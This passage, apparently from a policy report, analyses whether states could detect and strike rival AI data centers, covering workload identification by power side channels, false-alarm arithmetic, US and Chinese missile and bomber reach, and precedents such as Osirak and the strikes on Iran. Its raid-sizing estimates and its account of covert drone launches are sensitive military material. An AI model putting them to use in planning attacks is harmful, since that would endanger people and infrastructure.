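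Those results come from simulated data, and other equipment with a similar cycle could also set off the test. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used real hardware in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recording it running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy.

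Both methods are meant for inspectors with access to the site. A state planning an attack would have to plant its own meter inside a guarded campus or steal the operator's readings. Satellites can show that the site is in use. For example, Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that infrared images may reveal a building that stays at nearly the same temperature all day. They also think satellites are unlikely to tell AI data centers from others. That is somewhat too pessimistic, since Cottier and Bye were able to rule out part of Horinger from its cooling equipment, but satellites cannot show what the chips are computing.

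Even a perfect test for training would not identify a dangerous project, because many training runs are harmless and some of the most alarming work is inference, which means running models that are already trained. The AI systems doing research in Hendrycks's proposed red line would be running inference, so from outside, their data center could look much like one used to answer customers' questions.

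Dispersed work is even harder to recognize. Epoch AI notes that the buildings it counts as one data center may or may not share a network, so outsiders can't be sure whether the buildings are running one task or many. A developer may also train a model across several sites, or run the experiments behind it on clusters too small to attract attention. A rival watching only for one enormous training run could miss both.

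### How close the rival is

An attacker can't determine how capable a rival's AI is by counting its chips. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model it built with far less money and infrastructure than American companies had used for comparable models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as were many American developers. A government that had judged DeepSeek by its hardware would have underestimated it.

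Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can test them. But a published model shows only what its developer could do some time ago, and a government that expected a decisive advantage from its next model would have a strong reason to keep it secret. To learn what an unreleased model can do, an attacker would need a source among the researchers or access to the developer's internal network.

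China would probably find it easier than the United States to gather this intelligence. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes a report that circulated in the White House and found every new American AI data center vulnerable to Chinese spying. Delaney expects China to closely track technical work inside American projects. Chinese developers are probably much harder to infiltrate, partly because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on counterintelligence at home.

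Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a rival could watch AI development in the open and still misjudge how dangerous the result would be. The players in RAND's exercise debated even an American company's claim to have reached AGI. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, Chinese leaders could have accurate reports from inside American laboratories and still underestimate the danger.

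An intelligence service can also lose access when it matters most, because a government that took over its leading AI project would probably vet the staff and isolate the network, as China does in *AI 2027*. Until then, a service with enough access to judge a model might be able to copy it or spoil the training run, which would reduce the need for a strike. A state without very good intelligence would have little basis for launching one.

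### The observability argument

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that these difficulties undermine MAIM. Sabotage can deter a race only if each state can tell when the other is racing, and Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they can.

States would mostly watch compute, chips and data centers, which are poor measures of progress when a better algorithm can substitute for more hardware. Progress may also come in bursts, too fast for analysts to recognize it and for leaders to respond. Work spread across many companies and sites would be hard for any intelligence service to track. Spying can also cause a crisis, because the rival can't tell whether a spy has come to watch its progress or to steal its model.

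Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied a month later, also in AI Frontiers. They say poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They also say most projections give months to years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time to act. Inspections and other verification could improve visibility later, and states would have a reason to accept them because each could still sabotage the other.

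The point about races in general is a fair defense of MAIM, but it doesn't help a president decide whether to bomb a particular building, since the evidence is just as poor whatever its cause. The disagreement over the speed of takeoff matters more. Arnold worries about a takeoff lasting days or even minutes, which no spy agency could follow. If it takes a year, analysts could see chips shifting from serving customers to research and notice that new models were arriving faster. Delaney thinks months to years is likely, but he accepts that a large algorithmic breakthrough could take China by surprise.

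Verification works best between states that already cooperate. It could prevent a crisis by showing each side that the other isn't racing, but a government that wanted to hide a project could refuse inspections. Refusing would look suspicious but wouldn't prove that it had one, because governments also refuse inspections to protect military and commercial secrets.

Arnold's argument applies most strongly to kinetic strikes. A state that spoils a harmless training run by hacking wastes some of its rival's time and may never be caught, but a state that bombs a harmless data center has started a war by mistake. A state can therefore act on much worse intelligence at the lower steps of the escalation ladder than it can when launching a missile strike.

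### False alarms and missed warnings

An attacker can mistake a benign project for a threat or miss a real threat. In one scenario Arnold imagines, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and attacks, but China was only preparing a national cloud service. In another, American spies don't notice a powerful new kind of model until China has superintelligence.

An example shows how easily the first mistake can happen. Suppose an intelligence service reviews a rival's AI program to judge whether it is within months of a dangerous capability, and the true chance of that is 5 percent. The service issues a warning 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. These numbers are invented, but few intelligence officers would consider such a record poor.

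In 1,000 such reviews, the danger would be real in 50, and the service would give a warning in 40 of those. It would also give 95 false warnings in the other 950. A government that attacked after every warning would be wrong in 95 of 135 cases, or about 70 percent, and would still miss 10 of the 50 real dangers.

The service could demand stronger evidence before giving a warning. Suppose this cut false warnings from 10 percent to 2 percent, but the service then caught only half of the real dangers.

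| Result of 1,000 reviews | Ordinary standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger, warning given | 40 | 25 |
| Real danger missed | 10 | 25 |
| No danger, false warning | 95 | 19 |
| No danger, no warning | 855 | 931 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 30% | 57% |

Under the stricter standard, the government would still be wrong in more than four attacks out of ten, and it would now miss half the real dangers. Only better intelligence can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

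The attacker bears the losses from a strike whether or not the danger was real. If a strike averts a real danger half the time, a government acting on the ordinary standard has a 0.30 × 0.5, or about 15 percent, chance of averting one. The strike would be worthwhile only if the harm averted were nearly seven times the expected losses, including the risk of nuclear war, or about three and a half times under the stricter standard.

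The chance of a false warning also grows with repeated reviews. If the service reviewed a harmless program every three months, and each review were independent, the chance of at least one false warning in a year would be 34 percent under the ordinary standard and about 8 percent under the stricter one.

Warnings are more likely to be right when the danger itself is more likely. If the chance of danger were 30 percent instead of 5, about 77 percent of warnings would be right, even under the ordinary standard. But by then a strike would probably gain less time.

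Errors in estimates of a rival's AI progress would be systematic. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to spread false information that understates its progress, while companies seeking investment often overstate theirs. Leaders who already believe a rival is racing may also read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. Past intelligence failures over Iraq and Iran make this danger hard to dismiss. If each side thinks the other might attack because of a false warning, both have a reason to strike early.

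### What analysts ask governments to collect

CNAS recommends that the United States develop "a technically sophisticated way to track inputs to AGI," along with important performance thresholds for frontier AI. The inputs are easier to track because satellites and trade records already show many of them. Finding out whether a system has crossed a performance threshold requires testing it, and the United States can test only the Chinese models it can obtain. An intelligence program built on this advice could therefore have a good measure of China's capacity long before it could judge what China was about to achieve.

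Arnold wants governments to follow talent and energy, as well as new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. Following these technical advances would have given governments a better chance of anticipating DeepSeek's success, but they are harder to photograph than data centers. Governments could learn a good deal from the work that researchers publish, but companies are most likely to keep their most valuable methods secret.

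Human sources can be useful even when a data center is small. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that whistleblower programs and records of where each chip goes could still work if a developer split its project among small clusters. They also suggest examining the records of companies that supply specialized data center parts. Their proposals are for an international agreement under which governments would protect whistleblowers and share records, whereas a state spying on a hostile rival would have to recruit the informants and steal the records.

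Governments also need to understand the AI projects in their own countries. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants frontier companies to publish information about how far they have automated AI research. It asks Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would study this, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. Officials who had watched automated research develop at home would be better able to recognize it abroad. Publishing this information would also give China a source other than spies and rumors, which could make a false alarm in Beijing less likely.

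Delaney suggests a more drastic way to inform a rival, which is for a government that prefers mutual deterrence to a race to choose not to give its AI projects the highest level of cybersecurity. China could then watch American progress and would be less likely to attack out of ignorance. But the weaker security would also make it easier for China to steal the models.

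## Reaching targets inside a great power's homeland

A government that knew which buildings to hit would still have to get weapons to them. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centers in nearby countries. The United States and China are on opposite sides of the Pacific, and most of each country's data centers are inside its own borders. In their Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars expect this location to protect the data centers from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks." The United States could probably carry out such an attack on China with conventional weapons, but with heavy losses. China has far fewer ways to do the same to the United States.

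### American range and Chinese air defenses

An American attack would rely on stealth bombers, which can fly through air defenses and drop bombs close to their targets, and on cruise missiles, which ships and ordinary aircraft can launch from farther away.

The Mitchell Institute's *Strategic Attack* (2026) counts 141 American bombers, of which only the 19 stealth B-2s can reach targets deep inside defended territory. After allowing for training, repairs and other limits, the paper estimates that the B-2s could make five or six such flights a day. The institute, which belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, wants Congress to buy more bombers, so it has a reason to make the present force look inadequate, but the size of the fleet is public record. The Air Force is buying the B-2's successor, the B-21, at an estimated ten or fewer a year, and had none in service when the paper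 appeared in February.

The other 122 bombers would have to fire missiles from outside the reach of Chinese defenses. The Mitchell Institute puts the necessary distance from the coast at roughly 500 nautical miles (930 kilometers) in one passage and at least 800 (1,480 kilometers) in another. The extended-range version of the JASSM, the main air-launched missile, flies a little over 500 nautical miles. The Tomahawk, which the Navy fires from ships and submarines, flies 1,000 or more.

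| Distance of the launch point from the coast | JASSM | Tomahawk |
|---|---|---|
| 930 km | Just reaches the coast | Reaches about 930 km inland |
| 1,480 km | Falls short of the coast | Reaches about 370 km inland |

Many Chinese data centers are in or near coastal cities such as Shanghai and Guangzhou. But the government has also promoted computing hubs in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, which are very roughly 500 to 1,100 kilometers from the nearest sea. Tomahawks could reach some of these hubs from the closer launch distance, but none from the farther one. A submarine could approach the coast more safely than a ship, so its missiles could reach farther inland, but only a few of the Navy's submarines carry large numbers of Tomahawks.

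China defends its territory with radars, surface-to-air missiles and more than 1,900 fighters. A cruise missile takes about 50 minutes to fly 500 nautical miles, which gives the defenders time to find it and shoot it down. The Mitchell Institute also warns that mobile targets can move away during the flight, and that China could disrupt the sensors and data links that track them. These problems matter much less for a data center, because it does not move.

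War games have led analysts to opposite conclusions about flying over China. In January 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a report on a war game, played 24 times, about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. The report advised against planning to fly over the mainland because Chinese air defenses were too strong. By contrast, the Mitchell Institute quotes David Goldfein, then the Air Force chief of staff, who said in 2020 that a force with only long-range missiles and expendable aircraft "didn't win" in many games against major powers.

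These games are an imperfect guide to a strike on data centers. In the CSIS game, China's defenses are on alert and American bombers have urgent targets around Taiwan. A surprise attack in peacetime would face neither problem on the first night, so it would probably go better than the game suggests, though China would be on alert by the second night.

#### Bases that allies might refuse

Fighters and ground-launched missiles would have to operate from countries near China. The Army's new Precision Strike Missile, for example, has a range of just over 500 kilometers. Japan or the Philippines would risk Chinese retaliation by allowing such an attack, and would have little reason to do so over an American dispute about AI. According to Al Jazeera's *Rebuilding US weapons stockpile may ‘take years’ post-Iran war*, even the United Kingdom, which was much farther from the fighting, at first refused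 to let American aircraft use its bases for strikes on Iranian missile sites in 2026, though it later reversed that decision.

Ships can fire Tomahawks from international waters without another country's permission. B-2s can fly from the United States and back if tanker aircraft refuel them on the way, as happened in the June 2025 bombing of Iran. An American president could therefore attack without allied bases, but could not use most of the Air Force's fighters or much of the support that bombers usually have.

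### How many weapons a raid would take

A data center campus contains many targets because its data halls are spread over several buildings and each warhead damages a limited area. Planners therefore count aimpoints, the individual places a weapon has to hit. Attacking the power supply would need fewer weapons, but the chips would survive.

The July 2026 model of strikes on compute assumes at least several dozen targets. Suppose there are 40 campuses and that each aimpoint needs two hits. The number of missiles the attacker must launch is then

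campuses × aimpoints per campus × hits per aimpoint ÷ share of missiles that arrive.

The inputs below are invented, and they leave out any weapons the attacker would use against air defenses.

| Case | Aimpoints per campus | Share of missiles that arrive | Missiles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable to the attacker | 5 | 80% | 500 |
| Middle | 10 | 50% | 1,600 |
| Favorable to the defender | 20 | 25% | 6,400 |

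According to CSIS estimates summarized in Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026), the United States had more than 3,100 Tomahawks and 4,400 JASSMs before the 2026 war with Iran, and used over 1,000 Tomahawks and 1,100 JASSMs in the war. That left about 5,400 missiles. The middle case would use 30 percent of them, and the hardest case would need more than remain. A JASSM launched from a safe distance can barely reach the Chinese coast, so the roughly 2,100 remaining Tomahawks are a better measure of what the United States could fire at inland sites.

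Getting that many Tomahawks into position would also be difficult. A destroyer or cruiser typically carries between 10 and 61 of them, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, and has to return to port to reload. At the maximum load, 1,600 missiles would require 27 ships. China would probably notice so many warships gathering in the western Pacific, and the attacker would then lose much of the element of surprise.

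Money is a smaller obstacle than production time. At $2.6 million each, 1,600 missiles would cost about $4.2 billion, a tenth of the price of a one-gigawatt campus. Park estimates in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that Tomahawk stocks will not return to their prewar level until late 2030, because industry has recently made fewer than 200 a year. JASSM stocks should recover within months to a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in November that the Pentagon has no overarching plan to link production and funding to its total needs (described in John 2026, *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China*).

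The United States has plenty of guided bombs, which cost less than $100,000 each and hit as hard and as accurately as a JASSM, but an aircraft has to get close to use them. J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026) reports, citing CSIS's November update, that the plentiful weapons fly less than 300 miles and that using them widely requires control of the air, which the United States may not be able to gain over China.

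The B-2s could deliver some of these bombs. The middle case needs 800 hits, which would take 50 flights if each B-2 carried 16 of the larger bombs and every bomb hit. At the Mitchell Institute's rate, those flights would take eight to ten days. China would have more than a week to hunt for the aircraft, and each one it shot down would reduce the fleet by about 5 percent.

A surprise US attack could probably destroy a handful of Chinese data center campuses, especially those near the coast. Destroying several dozen looks possible in theory, but it would use up much of what the United States would need to defend Taiwan, and the attack would have to keep succeeding for days against an alerted enemy.

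### China's shorter reach

China would have to destroy more sites than the United States would, from farther away and with fewer suitable weapons. Its current bombers are not stealthy and have no bases near the American mainland. China has been developing a stealth bomber, the H-20, since 2016, and the Mitchell Institute thinks production may start in the next few years.

Most of China's conventional ballistic missiles have ranges suited to Taiwan, Japan and Guam. The US Defense Department estimates that a newer one, the DF-27, has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers. From Chinese territory, it could reach Alaska and Hawaii and, at the top of that range, perhaps the northwestern corner of the US mainland. It could not reach the states where most of the largest AI campuses are.

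China's intercontinental missiles could reach all of them, but these are nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that the United States could not know that an incoming DF-41 or DF-5B carried a conventional warhead. China also has too few of these missiles. The Defense Department estimated in 2024 that China had about 400. If China put one conventional warhead on each and fired them all, it could achieve half of the 800 hits in the middle case, but it would give up the core of its nuclear deterrent.

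Submarines could bring shorter-range missiles closer to their targets. China's newest attack submarines may be able to fire cruise missiles at targets on land, but they would have to cross the Pacific without the US Navy finding them, and each could carry only a small fraction of the missiles needed. Several of the largest American campuses are in Indiana, Tennessee, Texas and Wisconsin, roughly 1,500 to 3,000 kilometers from the Pacific. A submarine would need very long-range missiles to hit them from that ocean, or would have to travel much farther, to the Gulf of Mexico or the Atlantic.

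A merchant ship with missiles hidden in its containers could approach a port more easily than a submarine could. Arms makers in several countries have shown container launchers. The ship might manage one surprise salvo against sites near the coast. The US Navy and Coast Guard would then stop and search Chinese shipping, which would keep other ships from doing the same.

Distance is the main protection for American data centers. The United States has few surface-to-air missiles guarding its cities and factories, and by November 2026 it had used an estimated two-thirds of its prewar Patriot interceptors and half of its THAAD interceptors against Iran. The Mitchell Institute also considers the Air Force too small to guard American airspace while fighting a major war abroad. An attacker that could launch from nearby would face weak defenses.

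### Launching from inside the country

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases in what it called Operation Spiderweb. Over about 18 months, agents had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on trucks. Drivers parked the trucks near the bases, the cabins' roofs opened, and the drones flew the last few kilometers. One of the bases, in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine, well beyond the range of any missile Ukraine had.

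Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft at four bases. American officials told Reuters that the drones hit as many as 20 and destroyed about 10. By Ukraine's count, about one drone in three hit an aircraft. By the American count, Ukraine used about 12 drones for each aircraft destroyed, still a very good result for such cheap weapons. The attack shows that neither distance nor a great power's air defenses can fully protect a fixed site.

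Data centers would be harder to destroy in a similar attack than the bombers Ukraine hit, and easier to replace. Bombers parked in the open with fuel in their tanks burn easily, and Russia no longer makes the types that Ukraine hit. A small drone carries a few kilograms of explosive, which could start a fire or interrupt a data center's operations but would seldom destroy a large building full of servers. The drones that Iran used against Amazon's data centers were much bigger. The American copy of Iran's best-known attack drone carries a 40-pound warhead and has a range of roughly 500 miles, according to CSIS.

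The second problem is the number of sites. Ukraine attacked a handful of bases with 117 drones. Divided among 40 campuses, that would be about three drones each. An attacker with more drones would need more trucks, drivers and hiding places, and the police would have to miss all of them, because a single discovery could alert the whole country. If the police had a 2 percent chance of discovering the preparations at each campus, the chance of all 40 staying secret would be 45 percent. If they had a 5 percent chance at each campus, it would be 13 percent.

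Covert launch therefore adds more to China's ability to reach these targets than to that of the United States. It gives Beijing a conventional way to hit a few American campuses at once, which its air force and navy can't do now. The United States, an open society with busy ports, is also an easier place to prepare such an attack than China. But covert launch does not give Beijing a way to destroy most American compute, because China has no aircraft that could follow its drones to a place like Texas. Israel also launched drones from inside Iran in June 2025, but they helped clear the way for Israeli aircraft, which then did most of the bombing.

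### Data centers under rock

A government that feared any of these attacks could put its most important chips underground, as the UAE is considering. Cruise missiles would then be of little use. According to the Mitchell Institute, long-range missiles generally can't carry a warhead powerful enough to break through deep rock or thick concrete, and even several missiles fired at the same spot may fail.

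Only very heavy bombs can reach a deeply buried data center, and only stealth bombers can carry them through strong air defenses. The largest, the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, weighs 30,000 pounds, and a B-2 carries two. In June 2025, seven B-2s dropped 14 of these bombs on two Iranian nuclear sites, including 12 on the deeply buried plant at Fordow. At that rate, one buried data center would take six bombers, about as many as the B-2 fleet could send over China in a day. Chinese air defenses are also much stronger than those the B-2s faced in Iran.

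China has no comparable way to attack a buried site in the United States with conventional weapons. Delaney lists hardened underground data centers among the reasons that attacks might fail to stop American AI development.

Burying a data center protects its chips better than it protects their operation. A large data center always has some power and cooling equipment at or near the surface. An attacker could stop the computing by damaging that equipment, but the owner would keep the chips, and the attacker would have to strike again whenever the owner finished repairs. For a site with only a few thousand chips, the surface equipment could be small and easy to duplicate.

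### Why one raid is easier than a campaign

In the July 2026 model, attackers cause the longest delays when they keep destroying new compute as it appears. Such a campaign requires years of new weapons, fresh intelligence and access to the rival's airspace, whereas a single raid requires surprise and one large stock of weapons.

In the Mitchell Institute's account, the United States entered the Second World War with 155 B-17 bombers, and for two years its raids could reach German industry but could not keep up enough pressure to stop it from recovering. Germany used the time to improve its air defenses and spread its aircraft production over more sites, and by the end of the war it was making more fighters than at the beginning. The bombing did decisive damage only after American factories had built a far larger force. By mid-1944, the Eighth Air Force could send 2,000 heavy bombers on a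 single mission.

A small raid can still change what an enemy does. In April 1942, 16 American bombers did minimal damage to Japan, but the shock led its commanders to keep four fighter groups at home. After a raid on its data centers, a government would likewise move air defenses to the surviving sites, hide new ones and bury what it could, all of which would make the next attack harder.

If the struck country opens three new campuses a month and each takes 40 missiles, as in the middle case, the attacker would need 120 missiles a month, or 1,440 a year. The United States has been making fewer than 200 Tomahawks a year and has bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year on average over the past decade. Manufacturers have promised to raise Tomahawk output to more than 1,000 a year, but the large order in the Navy's 2027 budget request would not start to arrive until 2030. Until then, a campaign would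 shrink the stockpile every month, even if the United States fought no other war.

More stealth bombers would help, because they can use cheap bombs. The Air Force plans to buy at least 100 B-21s. The Mitchell Institute wants at least 200, along with 300 new fighters, to allow sustained operations deep inside China instead of one-off raids, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force needs far more B-21 bombers and F-47 fighters*. At ten B-21s a year, even the smaller fleet would take a decade to build, which is too late to use it against a rival that reached superintelligence in the next few years.

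Against Iran, the United States got around its missile shortage by destroying Iranian air defenses first. It hit more than 13,000 targets in 39 days and relied increasingly on short-range bombs as the defenses collapsed. To bomb Chinese data centers that way, it would first have to attack radars, missile batteries and airfields across much of China.

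## What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

No state is known to have bombed a data center to slow a rival's AI, so the closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, counts only three clear cases of attacks aimed specifically at nuclear sites. Norwegian saboteurs and their allies attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942–43. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States have since bombed Iran's nuclear sites in two wars. On at least three other occasions, a government considered attacking a nuclear program and decided against it.

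### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built research reactor near Baghdad in less than two minutes, before the reactor had started operating. Many officials later treated the raid as proof that a small strike can stop a nuclear program. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's program by as many as 15 years.

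Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* argues that Iraq's Osiraq reactor was a poor source of bomb material. Even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The CIA thought the reactor could make about 1 kilogram a year, Iraqi scientists thought 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. At those rates, Iraq would have needed between eight months and five years to make enough for one bomb, if nobody noticed. But French technicians worked at the site every day, and diverting that much plutonium would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France also supplied the fuel and could have stopped deliveries.

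After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are uncertain because much of what outsiders know comes from former Iraqi scientists, one of whom other experts have accused of exaggerating. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was gone, and built its new program in places they weren't inspecting. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their facilities, hide sources of heat from reconnaissance, and put up buildings with walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing.

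Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on newer Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, whereas Reiter thinks Iraq already wanted the bomb. She also finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. Even so, she writes, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

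The best argument for the raid is that it left Iraq with that slower route. Iraq had only one working centrifuge (a machine that enriches uranium) by August 1990, and it had no bomb when the Gulf War began in January 1991. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had not yet solved several bomb design problems, which would have delayed them whichever material they used. The program ended because Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors.

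The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes a classified State Department assessment written ten weeks after the raid. In it, American analysts judged that the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily but may have increased its interest in nuclear weapons. Inspectors were still shocked in 1991 by how far Iraq's secret program had advanced.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

Israel's attack on Syria had a better result. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, later judged that the building was very likely a reactor. Syria had been building it in secret with North Korean help. The Syrian government denied that it was a reactor, cleared the rubble and did not retaliate. Syria is not known to have built another reactor.

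The difference may depend on how advanced the program is, according to Braut-Hegghammer's brief. She suggests that an attack is most likely to end a program that has barely begun, because the government may decide that starting again costs too much and may not find another supplier. A country part of the way to making its own nuclear material might give up or rebuild. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and the attack gives it a stronger reason to want the bomb.

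Syria's nuclear program was at an early stage and depended on one foreign supplier. But civil war broke out less than four years after the strike, so nobody can tell whether Syria would have tried again without the war.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran, by contrast, made its own centrifuges and had enriched uranium to 60 percent purity, not far from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. The IAEA had found no credible sign of a coordinated weapons program. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025. On June 22, American B-2s dropped 14 of their heaviest bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawk missiles at Isfahan. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy 2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

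Estimates of the damage varied widely. The September 2025 estimate below comes from Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), and the February 2026 estimate comes from The Washington Times (2026). Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* reports both US intelligence estimates.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
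|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked report | Iran delayed by a few months |
| July 2025 | US officials | Iran delayed by around two years |
| Summer 2025 | US intelligence agencies | Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon |
| September 2025 | Institute for Science and International Security | Nearly 22,000 centrifuges destroyed or disabled |
| February 2026 | Steve Witkoff, a White House envoy | Iran about a week from enough enriched uranium for a bomb |
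| Spring 2026 | US intelligence agencies | Iran would still need up to a year |

Some of these estimates measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A country could have enough weapon-grade uranium within weeks and still need a year to finish a bomb. Witkoff's claim is the hardest to defend, because the institute found "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the bombed plants. Iran could have met his schedule only with working centrifuges somewhere else.

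#### What happened to the uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began, enough for about 10 weapons if enriched further. Most of it probably survived. ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and as much as 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, although the site is under constant surveillance.

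Before the attack, inspectors could visit all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. Iran has not let them return to any site that was bombed. On June 12, 2025, it had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), in November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

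#### The second war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, partly to stop it from building a nuclear weapon. This time they mostly bombed conventional military targets. Satellite images described by The Jerusalem Post show little new damage to the enrichment plants but attacks on sites linked to turning uranium into a weapon. Iran retaliated across the Gulf, including against Amazon's data centers. After two months of war, US intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Arab News concludes that a significantly longer delay may require destroying or removing Iran's uranium.

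In June, the two governments negotiated a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). Fighting resumed on July 8. In October, Vice President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war. The two sides were negotiating quietly by early November, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026). On November 19, Israel National News reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding that Iran let the inspectors back in (*Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

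Experts still disagree about what the two campaigns achieved. An Israeli diplomatic source told AFP (*Iran nuclear program 'set back' but not wiped out*) that Iran is no longer the "threshold power" it once was. That description is reasonable, since Iran has lost every enrichment plant it was known to be running. But in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*, Bunn (2026) expects the war to leave a weaker government that is more determined to build a nuclear deterrent. The fear that bombing would make Iran rush to finish a weapon has not come true so far, as Iran isn't known to have built one since 2025.

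### Attacks that governments rejected

#### The United States and China, 1963–64

The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified documents to reconstruct how American officials debated an attack on China's nuclear program before its first test. President Kennedy was alarmed enough that in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political costs and military risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation.

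China tested its bomb a month later. American analysts had expected the test later because they thought the bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou that was not ready. China instead used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, so bombing the reactor would not have prevented the test.

#### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, when China already had a small nuclear arsenal. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The US government indicated that it would be deeply concerned.

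There is less evidence about why Moscow held back than about why Washington did in 1964. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote in his memoirs that some commanders feared an endless war against China's huge population, and that the embassy in Washington warned of a strong American reaction. The Soviet government may also have meant the question mainly as a threat. If so, the threat worked, because China agreed to border talks that autumn.

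#### The United States and North Korea, 1994

In 1994, the Pentagon prepared a plan to bomb the reactor complex at Yongbyon, where North Korea could obtain plutonium. William Perry, then the defense secretary, was confident that the attack would destroy the reactor, but he rejected the plan because he expected North Korea to respond by invading the South. General Gary Luck, who commanded US forces in Korea, also said that if the United States carried out an attack like the one on Osirak, "they will be coming south." American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days.

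The United States and North Korea instead reached an agreement in October 1994 that froze North Korea's reactor for about eight years. The freeze lasted longer than any credible estimate of the delay from bombing Iran, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, after the agreement had collapsed.

### When states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps compiled every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested which conditions made an attack more likely. States were more willing to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fear of military retaliation or international condemnation did not reliably stop them.

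A history of violent conflict between two countries also made an attack more likely. The estimated effect is 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers later reran the original code on the original data and got the same number, which rules out an arithmetic error but does not test the result on new cases. The United States and China have not fought a war with each other since the Korean War, so an attack looks less likely on this measure.

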